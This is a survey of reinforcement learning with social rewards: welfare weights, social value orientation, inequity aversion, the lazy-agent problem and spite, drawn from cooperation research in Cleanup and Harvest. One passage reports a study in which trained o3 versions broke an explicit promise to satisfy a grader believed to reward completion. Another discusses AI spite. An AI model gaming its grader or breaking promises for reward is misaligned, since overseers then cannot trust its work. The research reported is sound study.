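# Reinforcement learning agents whose reward depends on others

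## What makes a reward depend on someone else

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, called its reward. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. The reward usually measures how well the agent itself has done, such as the points it has won in a game or the metres it has walked as a robot. A designer can also make the reward depend on someone else, for instance on how much another agent has earned or how favourably a person judges the agent's work. Much of the research on such social rewards starts from the problem that agents that learn only from their own results often do not cooperate, even when all of them would gain by it.

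At each time step, an agent observes a state, the situation it is in, and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state. Learning changes the policy to raise the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away adds 7.29 to the return. Since most of the return comes from future rewards, many algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates the return to expect from each state. An empty corridor gives no reward, but it has a high value if it leads to food.

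### Several learners in one environment

When several agents share an environment, the next state and each agent's reward depend on what all of them do. Researchers call this a Markov game. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which every player sees only part of the state, receives its own reward and maximises its own discounted return. Each player's learning problem also keeps changing, because the others change their policies at the same time.

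Interests can clash in such a game, and the prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example. Two agents each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the agent's reward and the second is its partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent earns more by defecting whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect. Hughes and colleagues separate two motives for defecting. Greed is the motive to get 5 instead of 3 when the partner cooperates, and fear is the motive to get 1 instead of 0 when the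 partner defects. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear.

A single choice between two buttons leaves out most of what makes cooperation hard to learn, so many experiments use two grid games in which cooperating takes a long series of moves. Hughes and colleagues ran both games with five agents. In each game, an agent gets a reward of 1 for every apple it eats.

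In Cleanup, apples grow in a field watered by a river some distance away. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the water, which is the saturation point. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing at saturation. (The appendix gives the chance of a new apple as 0.125x for a river at saturation x, which would make apples grow fastest when the river is dirtiest, but the rest of the description requires the chance to fall as x rises.) Each episode begins with the river saturated, so no agent can eat until at least one cleans. Cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the apples. Each agent therefore does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if all five stay there, none of them gets any reward.

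In Harvest, which other researchers call Commons Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot grows an apple with probability 0.05 if there are three or more apples within two squares, 0.02 if there are two, 0.005 if there is one, and zero if there are none. An apple therefore takes about 20 steps on average to regrow in a well-stocked patch, and about 200 with only one other apple nearby. Once the agents strip a patch, it stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Cooperating means leaving apples uneaten, which is hard when another agent may take them.

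Both games also give every agent a fining beam. A hit lowers the firing agent's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, which equals the reward from fifty apples.

To check that these games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues altered the environment to force some agents to cooperate or defect, for example by removing an agent's ability to clean, and then compared the rewards of cooperators and defectors. The payoffs were those of a dilemma. Defection also brings an immediate reward, while the damage builds up over hundreds of steps, so a learner has trouble connecting the apple it ate with the bare field that followed. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) note in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that ordinary independent learners fail to cooperate in both games, which they still use as test cases.

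### Own reward and training reward

A designer who wants better results in Cleanup can change the reward signal the agents learn from without changing the rules of the game. This idea predates work on social rewards. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) fixed a measure of success, which they called fitness, then searched through thousands of reward functions for the one whose agents achieved the highest fitness.

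In one experiment, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Researchers tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. All the functions that beat the best purely fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a lot, because an agent that found drinking too rewarding had too little time to eat.

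A second experiment hid food in boxes, and in one version no food appeared until halfway through the agent's life. The best reward favoured the moment when a box was half open. Agents trained on it spent the first half of their lives learning to open boxes, so they already knew how when food appeared.

Singh and colleagues call a reward of this kind intrinsic because it makes an activity rewarding in itself, as curiosity or play seems to be. An extrinsic reward defines a specific task, though they admit that the line between the two is hard to draw precisely. For social rewards, it is enough to distinguish an agent's own reward from its training reward. Its own reward is the payoff that the environment gives it for its own results, such as 1 for an apple. Its training reward is the total that the learning algorithm maximises. Mohamed and colleagues write the relation as uᵢ = rᵢ + Fᵢ, where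 uᵢ is agent i's training reward, rᵢ is its own reward, and Fᵢ is a term computed from how all the agents have been doing. If Fᵢ is always zero, the two rewards are the same and the agent is an ordinary selfish learner.

The experiments with food and water are also a reason for caution in inferring a designer's motives from a reward formula. A designer may add concern for others to the training reward because the group matters, or because agents with that concern earn more reward for themselves.

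### A test for social rewards

In a Markov game, other agents affect everybody's reward, so defining a social reward as one that other agents can affect is far too broad. When a neighbour eats the last apple in Harvest, it lowers every nearby agent's own reward, however selfish those agents are.

A better test holds the agent's own reward fixed, changes something about the others, and checks whether the training reward changes. If it can change, the reward is social. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 when both cooperate. If the partner's payoff were raised to 4 and the agent's stayed at 3, a selfish agent's training reward would still be 3, but the training reward of an agent trained on the sum of both payoffs would rise from 6 to 7. The change has to be hypothetical because no two cells of the original table give the agent the same payoff.

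A selfish agent that cooperates because cooperating increases its own reward fails the test. Suppose the dilemma repeats forever, and the partner cooperates until the agent first defects and defects from then on. Steady cooperation earns the agent a discounted total of 3/(1 − γ). Defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when γ is 1/2 or more; at γ = 0.9 the totals are 30 and 14. So a patient agent cooperates, which benefits the partner, but raising only the partner's payoff would not change the agent's training reward.

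A shared team score is harder to classify. If it adds up what the members earn separately, as when five agents in Harvest each train on the total number of apples eaten, the reward passes the test because one more apple for a teammate raises everyone's training reward. But some environments produce only a joint result. In a football match, the whole side wins or loses, so no player has a separate reward to hold fixed and the test can't be applied. A shared score that passes can still be a poor way to train agents. Hughes and colleagues reject it partly because of the lazy agent problem, in which an agent collects reward for its teammates' work and so learns little about what its own actions contributed.

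Modelling other agents is not enough to pass, because the model may affect only the agent's choice of action and not its reward. A chess program may predict its opponent's next ten moves, but it uses the prediction to choose its own move, and the reward for winning stays the same. The agents that Mohamed and colleagues built estimate how rewarding a situation is for another agent. In one version of the method, that estimate becomes part of the training reward, so those agents pass. They would not pass if they used the estimate only to predict where the other agent would walk next.

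When one agent pays another, whether the recipient's reward passes the test depends on how the payment is counted. In Cleanup and Harvest, fines arrive through the environment, in the same currency as apples, and Hughes and colleagues count them in the target's ordinary reward. An agent that cleans to avoid a fine therefore fails the test, much like someone who works for a wage. A designer could instead treat payments as a separate term that another agent controls and that the learning algorithm adds to the apples. The payer could then change the payment while the agent's own reward stayed the same, so the reward would pass. It would pass only in a weak sense, because it would depend on the payer's decision but not on the payer's welfare.

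### What a social reward can depend on

The payment case shows that two rewards can both be social and have little else in common. Social rewards differ in which fact about others affects them, and four kinds of fact appear in the research.

The reward most often depends on how others fare, such as how many apples a neighbour has eaten. A designer can add the neighbour's apples to the agent's reward, subtract them, or penalise a gap between the two agents' totals (inequity aversion). A reward can also depend on what others are able to do. If an agent blocks the only path to the orchard, its neighbour loses options even before the neighbour gets hungry, and a reward based on apples eaten would reflect that loss late or never. Some rewards depend on how a person or another agent judges the agent's conduct. Others depend on how the members of a group treat one another, for example whether somebody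 fined an agent that had been cleaning.

These facts do not always change together. Flattery may make a person's judgement more favourable without making that person better off, and a deserved fine makes the person fined poorer.

Economists have a similar list for people. Jason Collins's teaching notes on behavioural economics, *Social preferences*, divide the subject into distribution (who gets what), reputation (what others think) and reciprocity (answering others' intentions in kind). The notes have no separate heading for options. Some evidence that people have such preferences comes from the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. A player who cared only about money would keep all of it, but most subjects give away between 10 and 50 per cent, according to the research that Hughes and colleagues cite.

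### Whether every agent that maximises reward is selfish

An obvious objection is that the agent still maximises its own training reward, whatever the designer writes into the formula, so its help looks like just another means to that reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's hypothesis that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal seems to invite this objection. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports this "reward hypothesis" from a 2023 discussion, in which one example was a person who picks up litter partly for the approval it brings. The objection resembles psychological egoism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) describes as the claim that each person has a single ultimate aim, her own welfare.

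Calling a reward the agent's "own" doesn't settle whether it depends on someone else, because every reward is the agent's own in the sense that it drives that agent's learning. Singh and colleagues point out that an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, for instance in its dopamine system, whatever outside event triggers them. We therefore can't tell what a signal depends on from where it arises. Sutton's hypothesis doesn't settle the question either, since it equally fits an agent rewarded for its own meals and one rewarded for another's.

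A critic can accept all that and still argue that the agent wants the signal and treats the other's meal as a means to it. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, answers the similar claim that people want other things only as a means to pleasure. He separates what a desire is about from what keeps it going. Under what he calls inferential hedonism, a person wants her friend to recover only because she believes the recovery will bring her pleasure. Under reinforcement hedonism, she may want the recovery for its own sake, though the desire lasts only because it is associated with pleasure.

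Garson discusses a case from Sober and Wilson's work on the evolution of altruism. Natural selection could have led parents to care for their children by giving them an ultimate desire for the children's welfare. It could also have given them a desire only for their own pleasure and made child care pleasurable to them. Both sorts of parent feed the child and enjoy it, so we cannot tell from a parent's enjoyment which sort they are.

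Alex Turner argues in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that training reward strengthens whatever routines led to it, and that a desire for reward need not be among them. Rewarding an agent for picking up trash, for example, strengthens the routines that led it to recognise trash and put it away. The aim an agent learns can also differ from the event that was rewarded. In one old experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right-hand end of the level.

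Turner went further and predicted that deep reinforcement learning would not produce agents that primarily value their reward. Newer evidence from language models is less favourable to this prediction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's output. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; other copies learned the reverse. The researchers then gave every copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that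 the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

So some trained models do act on their beliefs about what earns reward, and this tendency grew over the run. The method cannot show whether such a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The result also doesn't prove the egoist right, because the egoist claims that every agent is like this by definition, and a model that ignored the documents would have shown no gap. If an agent is trained on someone else's welfare, its behavior can't show whether it wants that welfare or a high score on the measure of it until the two diverge, because until then an agent that wants either one behaves the same.

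## Counting another agent's gains as one's own, or as losses

The simplest way to make a reward depend on how another agent fares is to add a multiple of the other's reward to the agent's own. If agent i's own reward is rᵢ and its partner's is rⱼ, the training reward is

uᵢ = rᵢ + w·rⱼ

where w is the welfare weight. An agent with w = 0 is selfish. With w = 1, a point for the partner counts exactly as much as a point for the agent itself. A negative weight turns the partner's gains into losses, which is a simple form of spite. The weight works like an exchange rate: an agent with w = 0.5 does better to give up 1 point whenever its partner gains more than 2 by it, and an agent with w = −0.5 does better to give up 1 point whenever its partner loses more than 2.

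### How much concern the prisoner's dilemma requires

The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the partner defects, the agent's training reward is 5w for cooperating and 1 + w for defecting, so cooperating is better once w exceeds 1/4. If the partner cooperates, the reward is 3 + 3w for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so cooperating is better only once w exceeds 2/3.

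An agent needs less concern for its partner to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because it gives up less and the partner gains more. When it cooperates with a defector, the agent loses 1 point and the partner gains 4. When it cooperates with a cooperator, the agent loses 2 points and the partner gains 3. Each threshold is the agent's loss divided by the partner's gain.

Between the two thresholds lies a different game. With w = 1/2 for both agents, the training rewards are:

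| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Each agent now does best by doing the opposite of its partner, which makes this a game of Chicken. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, the weight has removed fear as a motive for defecting but not greed. In the two stable outcomes where neither agent randomises, one cooperates and still receives 0 from the environment, while the other defects and receives 5. Their total of 5 is much better than the 2 they would get from mutual defection, so moderate concern on both sides can help the group a great deal and still leave one member with nothing. There is also an equilibrium in which each agent cooperates with probability 2/3 and earns about 2.6 on average.

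When w is above 2/3, cooperation is the better choice whatever the partner does. Negative weights strengthen the incentive to defect. A selfish agent gains 1 or 2 points of training reward by defecting, depending on what its partner does, while an agent with w = −1 gains 5 in either case.

### One weight on several scales

Researchers write the same idea in different ways, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use a mixture, (1 − α)rᵢ + αrⱼ, in which α is the share of the training reward that comes from the partner. Others borrow the term social value orientation from social psychology, where it means a person's preferred division of resources between self and others, and express it as an angle θ. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value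 Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use the formula

uᵢ = rᵢ cos θ + r̄ sin θ

where r̄ is the average reward of all the other agents. With one partner, dividing through by cos θ gives back the linear form with w = tan θ. Multiplying every training reward by the same positive number does not change which act is best, so the three versions recommend the same acts.

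| | Welfare weight w | Partner's share α | Angle θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −1 | – | −45° |
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| Cooperates with a defector above | 1/4 | 1/5 | 14° |
| Cooperates with a cooperator above | 2/3 | 2/5 | 34° |
| Counts both equally | 1 | 1/2 | 45° |
| Counts only the partner | no finite value | 1 | 90° |

In larger groups, the result depends on whether the formula uses the average or the sum of the others' rewards. An agent at 45 degrees among four others gives each of them only 1/4 of the weight it gives itself, because r̄ divides their total by four. It should therefore give up an apple only if the others gain more than four apples in total. If the formula instead put a weight of 1 on the sum, the agent should give up an apple if the others gain more than one in total.

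Researchers have also used the angle outside grid games. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) builds a car's reward from the car's own objective and a pedestrian's, weighted by the cosine and sine of the angle. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) reports studies in which people collected coins alongside agents trained at 0 or 45 degrees. In the first study, participants rated the 45-degree agents much warmer than the 0-degree agents (2.52 against 0.75 on average) and slightly less competent (2.10 against 2.42). Perceived warmth was also a better predictor of which agent people said they preferred than the score they had earned with it.

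All these versions require the designer or the agent to know the others' rewards, as Mohamed and colleagues point out. A later section covers agents that have to estimate them.

### A target ratio instead of a weight

An earlier construction with the same name works quite differently. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, first turn the rewards that agents actually receive into an angle, the arctangent of r̄/rᵢ. It is 45 degrees when the agent and the others get the same, and 90 degrees when the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle, and its training reward is

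uᵢ = rᵢ − k·|target angle − actual angle|

where k sets the strength of the penalty. Social value orientation here means a preferred ratio, and the agent loses training reward when the actual ratio departs from it in either direction.

Suppose an agent at 45 degrees can choose between two acts. The first gives 3 points to the agent and 3 to its partner, and the second gives 3 to the agent and 5 to its partner. The weighted sum is higher for the second act, since the partner gains and the agent loses nothing. Under the target angle, the first act has no penalty, while the second produces an angle of about 59 degrees and a penalty for being 14 degrees off. An agent with a target angle should therefore choose the first act and deny its partner the extra 2 points, however small k is.

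The two constructions also differ for complete altruists. With a target of 90 degrees, an agent that gets nothing has the same training reward whether its partner gets 1 point or 100, because both outcomes produce the target angle. Under the weighted sum at 90 degrees, the agent's reward is a hundred times larger when its partner gets 100 points. Rewarding a target angle is thus closer to preferring a certain distribution than to caring about anyone's welfare. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* replaced the target angle with the weighted sum but kept the name, so readers who see "an agent with an orientation of 45 degrees" have to check which formula the researchers used.

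### Finding the better outcome in a stag hunt

In a stag hunt, neither agent loses by cooperating once both expect it, but getting both to expect it is difficult. Two players each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and foraging, which is safe. Peysakhovich and Lerer call the payoffs h for hunting together, c for foraging while the other hunts, m for both foraging and g for hunting alone, where h > c ≥ m > g. Hunting together and foraging together are both stable, but selfish learners often end up foraging, because a little doubt about the partner is enough to make foraging seem better. Each then sees the other forage and grows more doubtful.

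Let h = 2 and c = m = 1, as in their simplest experiment, and let g = −2. A selfish agent that expects its partner to hunt with probability p gets 2p − 2(1 − p) on average from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it should hunt only if p is above 3/4. If the agent has a welfare weight of 1, hunting together is worth 4 to it, foraging together is worth 2, and a mismatch is worth −1 whichever of the two gets hurt. It should then hunt if p is above 3/8. The threshold falls because the agent now takes into account that its partner will be hurt if it forages while the partner hunts.

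Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the more either player cares about the other, the wider the range of starting beliefs from which the players learn to hunt together. If one player cares enough, they learn to do so from any starting beliefs short of certainty. In some games, that player must give its own reward no weight. But the result gives a designer who cares only about one agent's own reward a reason to make that agent care about its partner.

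Their experiments compared α = 0 with α = 0.5. In the two-player matrix game, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed a good outcome. When five agents played on a star-shaped network, a single prosocial agent at the centre greatly raised the chance that everyone would hunt, but when every agent played with every other, one prosocial agent had little influence. The experiments also included a "weak-link" game, in which five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5 and receive a multiple of the group's lowest effort, minus their own effort. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial, because a player that raises its effort above the lowest doesn't change anyone else's payoff, so concern for the others gives it no reason to try harder.

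The researchers then moved to games on a five-by-five grid, with agents learning from raw pixels. One game, also called Harvest, has different rules from the apple game. A young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, and a mature plant gives 2 points to both players, so the players do best if both wait. Making one agent prosocial helped, because once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. It helped little in a grid version of the stag hunt, where the stag chases the nearest agent and hurts any agent that meets it alone. A welfare weight can make the better outcome more attractive, but the agents still have to come across it. Agents moving at random were far more likely to get hurt than to reach the stag together, and they learned to avoid it before finding out what a joint hunt was worth.

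Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn against very large weights. When α is 0.5 or less, an agent gains by sacrificing its own reward only if the pair's total rises. Above 0.5, it may gain by giving up 3 points so that its partner gets 2. Outside stag hunts, a partner may exploit a prosocial agent, as discussed in a later section.

### Uniform and mixed groups

McKee and colleagues tested their target-angle reward in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies once agents have eaten all its apples. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. Twelve populations for each game were uniform, four at each of 0, 45 and 90 degrees. Another 80 were mixed, with angles spread around an average between 15 and 75 degrees. The table gives some of their results for a group's total reward and for equality, where 1 means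 all agents earn the same and 0 means one agent earns everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

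Populations of uniform altruists earned the highest total reward in HarvestPatch, but a few agents got nearly all of it. Each agent's target favoured leaving the apples to others, but some agents still had to eat them. A minority specialised in eating, against their own target, while most agents supported the group. Because a high total can hide this inequality, McKee and colleagues also compared the median agent's reward. It was higher in the mixed populations than in the uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

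They conclude that diversity helps, but their comparison doesn't isolate diversity. The best mixed populations averaged 75 degrees, and they trained no uniform population at 75 degrees for comparison. At 45 degrees, where they trained both kinds, the totals were close in both games. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles went with a slightly higher median in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, but they found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup. Part of the advantage may come from a strong concern for others that stops short of complete altruism.

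The angles did affect individual behaviour in the expected direction. In one mixed population for each game, agents with higher target angles cleaned more of the river, left the last apple in more patches and stayed further from other agents. They were still somewhat more selfish than their targets implied.

Madhushani and colleagues used mixed angles, this time with the weighted sum, to produce training partners with different orientations. They trained a selfish agent against these partners and then paired it with new ones. In games like Chicken and the stag hunt, the agent learned to adjust to each partner, which helped with some of the new ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, it settled on one policy for all partners and did poorly with new ones.

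### The lazy-agent problem

Giving everyone's reward a welfare weight of 1 creates a shared team score, and with it the lazy-agent problem that Hughes and colleagues raised. Suppose two agents train on their total number of apples. One collects ten per episode while the other stands still. Both receive a reward of 10, so the idle agent is rewarded as if standing still had earned the apples. This is one form of credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions, and here whose actions, produced a reward.

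The idle agent could learn to help, since an eleventh apple would raise its reward to 11. But its partner's haul also varies between episodes, and the idle agent can't easily tell that variation from the effect of its own actions. If five agents' scores vary independently and by the same amount, their total has five times the variance of a single score, so an agent needs about five times as many episodes to detect the same effect. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) adds that agents have trouble distinguishing a teammate's exploration from random events in the environment, especially when they see only part of it. The idle agent's early attempts to help may also hinder its partner. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), once one agent has learned a useful policy, a second can learn not to explore because its exploration disturbs the first.

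One remedy is to credit an agent only for what its action changed. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman, 2021) describes an existing method, COMA, which holds the teammates' actions fixed and compares the estimated group return from the agent's action with the average over the other actions it could have taken. If the team would have scored 10 whatever the idle agent did, that agent's credit is 0. Ivanov and colleagues apply COMA only to the social part of the reward. Each agent learns one value function for its own reward and another for the group's, and combines them when it acts.

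Even with better credit assignment, the result can be unfair. Ivanov and colleagues found that fully social agents might concentrate all the rewards in one agent, since this can still maximise the total. They compare this to a driverless car that waits at a crossroads forever because that lowers everyone's average arrival time. Agents that gave their own reward some weight refused such sacrifices, and in some cases they also earned more as a group.

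### Adding a taste for equality

A weighted sum gives the same value to outcomes of 5 and 5 and of 10 and 0 when the weights are equal. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, change this with a formula from economics:

u = (s·rᵢ^ρ + (1 − s)·rⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here s is the weight on the agent's own reward, and ρ controls how strongly the agent prefers equal outcomes. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values favour equality. (The paper says that agents ignore inequality at ρ = 0, but under the formula they do so at ρ = 1.) With s = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 5 for rewards of 5 and 5, 4.5 for rewards of 8 and 2, and 2.5 for rewards of 10 and 0. The researchers apply the formula to each agent's discounted return, because two agents that take turns eating would otherwise look unequal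 at every step.

They trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning action failed half the time. With the new reward, at s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, both agents learned to clean regularly in nine out of ten runs. When pairs trained on their average reward, one agent cleaned and the other ate in all ten runs, and selfish pairs divided the work the same way. The average-reward pairs cleaned almost as much in total as the pairs with the new reward, but they earned 0.18 apples per step, compared with 0.31 for the new reward.

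That comparison changes two things at once, because s = 0.3 also gives the partner more weight than an average does. A further test in Cleanup separated the two. With s fixed at 0.3, lowering ρ made both rewards and work more equal but had no significant effect on the total amount of cleaning. Raising the weight on the partner increased the cleaning, until at the extreme one agent again did nearly all of it. In Harvest, most of the effect came from concern for the other agent, and the preference for equality made little difference. The Harvest comparison used the same random seed for every method. Most of the experiments had only two agents, so it is unclear how far the result extends to larger groups.

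Duggins, Stewart and Eliasmith (2022) asked in *Reinforcement Learning, Social Value Orientation, and Decision Making* whether a similar reward describes people. Their reward adds a weighted share of the other player's coins to the agent's own and subtracts a penalty for any gap between the two. Agents and 198 human participants played a game in which one player hands over coins, the coins triple, and the other player decides how many to return. Agents with social rewards were more generous than selfish agents and less likely to keep everything on the last turn, and the same was true of participants who said they had tried to earn a high score for both players. But the agents with social rewards matched those participants' choices no better than the selfish agents did.

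### Spite and relative standing

When an agent loses little by harming another, even a slightly negative weight on the other's reward can make the harm rewarding. In Cleanup and Harvest, the fining beam takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits. If the firing agent puts weight w on the target's reward, a hit changes its training reward by −1 − 50w, which is a gain for any w below −0.02.

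A designer can also create a negative weight unintentionally by rewarding relative standing. If two agents each train on the margin between their scores, rᵢ − rⱼ, each has a weight of −1 on the other. An agent then earns more reward when it scores 1 and the other scores 0 than when both score 3. In a group of n agents, a reward for beating the others' average puts a weight of −1/(n − 1) on each of them, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Each hit from the beam is therefore worth 11.5 points with five agents and nothing with 51.

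In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) define spite more broadly, as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences under at least some conditions. This covers vengefulness and hostility to a particular group as well as a general wish to harm. They think training could produce spite in four ways, one of which is competition. If a developer keeps whichever agent scores highest, lowering the others' scores helps an agent survive, so selection can favour agents that want to harm others. An agent might also learn spite from human examples, such as retaliation that doesn't benefit the person retaliating, or develop it when a milder tendency generalises badly to new situations.

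Spite may also work as a commitment. Madhushani and colleagues use a version of Chicken that pays 3 each if both players cooperate, 5 to a lone defector and 2 to its partner, and 0 each if both defect. A selfish player gives way to a defector, since 2 is better than 0. For a player with welfare weight w, giving way is worth 2 + 5w, which is negative when w is below −0.4. Such a player defects whatever its partner does, and a selfish partner who knows this does best to cooperate. The spiteful player then earns 5 points of its own reward, though two spiteful players together earn nothing. The advantage also depends on the partner knowing about the spite, and Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which selection does not favour such preferences when others can't observe them.

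To reduce the risk, they propose selecting agents for absolute rather than relative performance, adding some reward for benefiting others, and filtering spiteful behaviour out of human demonstrations. They think these measures are somewhat more likely to help than to harm. Their main concern is that rivals might drive harder bargains with an AI they believed to be less spiteful.

Competitive training need not leave an agent with a lasting wish to harm, though. In chess, every gain for one side is a loss for the other, yet a program can learn to win without representing what its opponent wants. An agent may also lower a rival's score purely as a means to a better position, and stop when that no longer helps. Macé and colleagues say there would be reason to give up this line of work if there were evidence that networks fail to learn such motives even after extensive training with other agents,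 or that early motives of this kind never survive into an agent's final goals. A commenter on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* argued that the comparison with human evolution holds only if training includes a phase of competition between agents, which the training of language models did not at the time.

A negative weight in the training reward is therefore a reason to look for spite in the trained agent, but not proof of it. Spite is hard to identify because developers may want an agent to punish others for breaking agreements, and an agent that punishes to deter can behave just like one that values the harm itself. Macé and colleagues suggest examining the reasoning behind a punishment as well as the act. The two kinds of agent should also behave differently when punishing lowers their own payoff and can't deter anyone, such as in a last encounter that nobody else will hear about.

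## Rewarding fair shares

A welfare weight values an extra point for the partner equally whether the partner is far ahead of the agent or far behind. Many people care about the difference. They will give something to a person who has less than they do, and resent a person who has more. In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt put both reactions into one formula, which Hughes and colleagues later turned into a training reward for agents in Cleanup and Harvest. For two agents, the formula is

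uᵢ = rᵢ − α·max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β·max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The envy weight, α, multiplies the amount by which the agent is behind, and the guilt weight, β, multiplies the amount by which it is ahead. (This α is not the α of the previous section, which was the partner's share.) Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.25, and two agents earn 4 and 10. The poorer agent's training reward is 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1, and the richer agent's is 10 − 0.25 × 6 = 8.5. In a larger group, each penalty is an average over all the other agents.

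Inequity aversion is equivalent to a welfare weight that depends on who is ahead. An agent that is ahead maximises (1 − β)rᵢ + βrⱼ, so its welfare weight is β/(1 − β). An agent that is behind maximises (1 + α)rᵢ − αrⱼ, so its weight is negative, at −α/(1 + α). The same agent may therefore help a poorer partner and harm a richer one.

In the chapter *Distribution* of his notes on behavioural economics, Jason Collins uses the ultimatum game to show why economists wanted the envy term. One player proposes how to split $10, and the responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. A positive welfare weight can't explain a refusal, because refusing hurts both players. But a responder with an envy weight of 0.5 values an offer of x dollars, where x is below 5, at x − 0.5(10 − 2x) = 2x − 5. This is negative for any offer below $2.50, so the responder does better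 by refusing.

### Guilt and envy in the prisoner's dilemma

With these two penalties, the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | −5α, 5 − 5β |
| **Agent defects** | 5 − 5β, −5α | 1, 1 |

Defecting against a cooperator earns 5 but puts the agent 5 ahead, so it is worth 5 − 5β. Cooperating is at least as good when β is 0.4 or more, which makes mutual cooperation stable. This is equivalent to the earlier requirement, because an agent with β = 0.4 that is ahead acts as if it had a welfare weight of 2/3.

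The difference appears when the partner defects. An agent with a welfare weight above 2/3 cooperates anyway. An inequity-averse agent gets 1 by defecting and −5α by cooperating, so it defects however large its guilt weight is, because it is never ahead. Mutual defection therefore stays stable. Guilt has removed greed as a motive for defecting but not fear, and the game has become a stag hunt. (A moderate welfare weight did the opposite and produced Chicken.)

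Envy adds to the fear of cooperating while the partner defects. With β = 0.5 and no envy (α = 0), an agent should cooperate if it thinks its partner will cooperate with probability at least 2/3. If α is also 0.5, this threshold rises to 7/8.

### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

The formula compares two final payoffs, but agents in Cleanup and Harvest eat apples at different moments, and a step-by-step comparison would penalise even agents that take turns. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running sums in which older rewards gradually fade:

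eᵢ(t) = γλ·eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a further number that sets how fast the past fades. With N agents, the training reward at step t is

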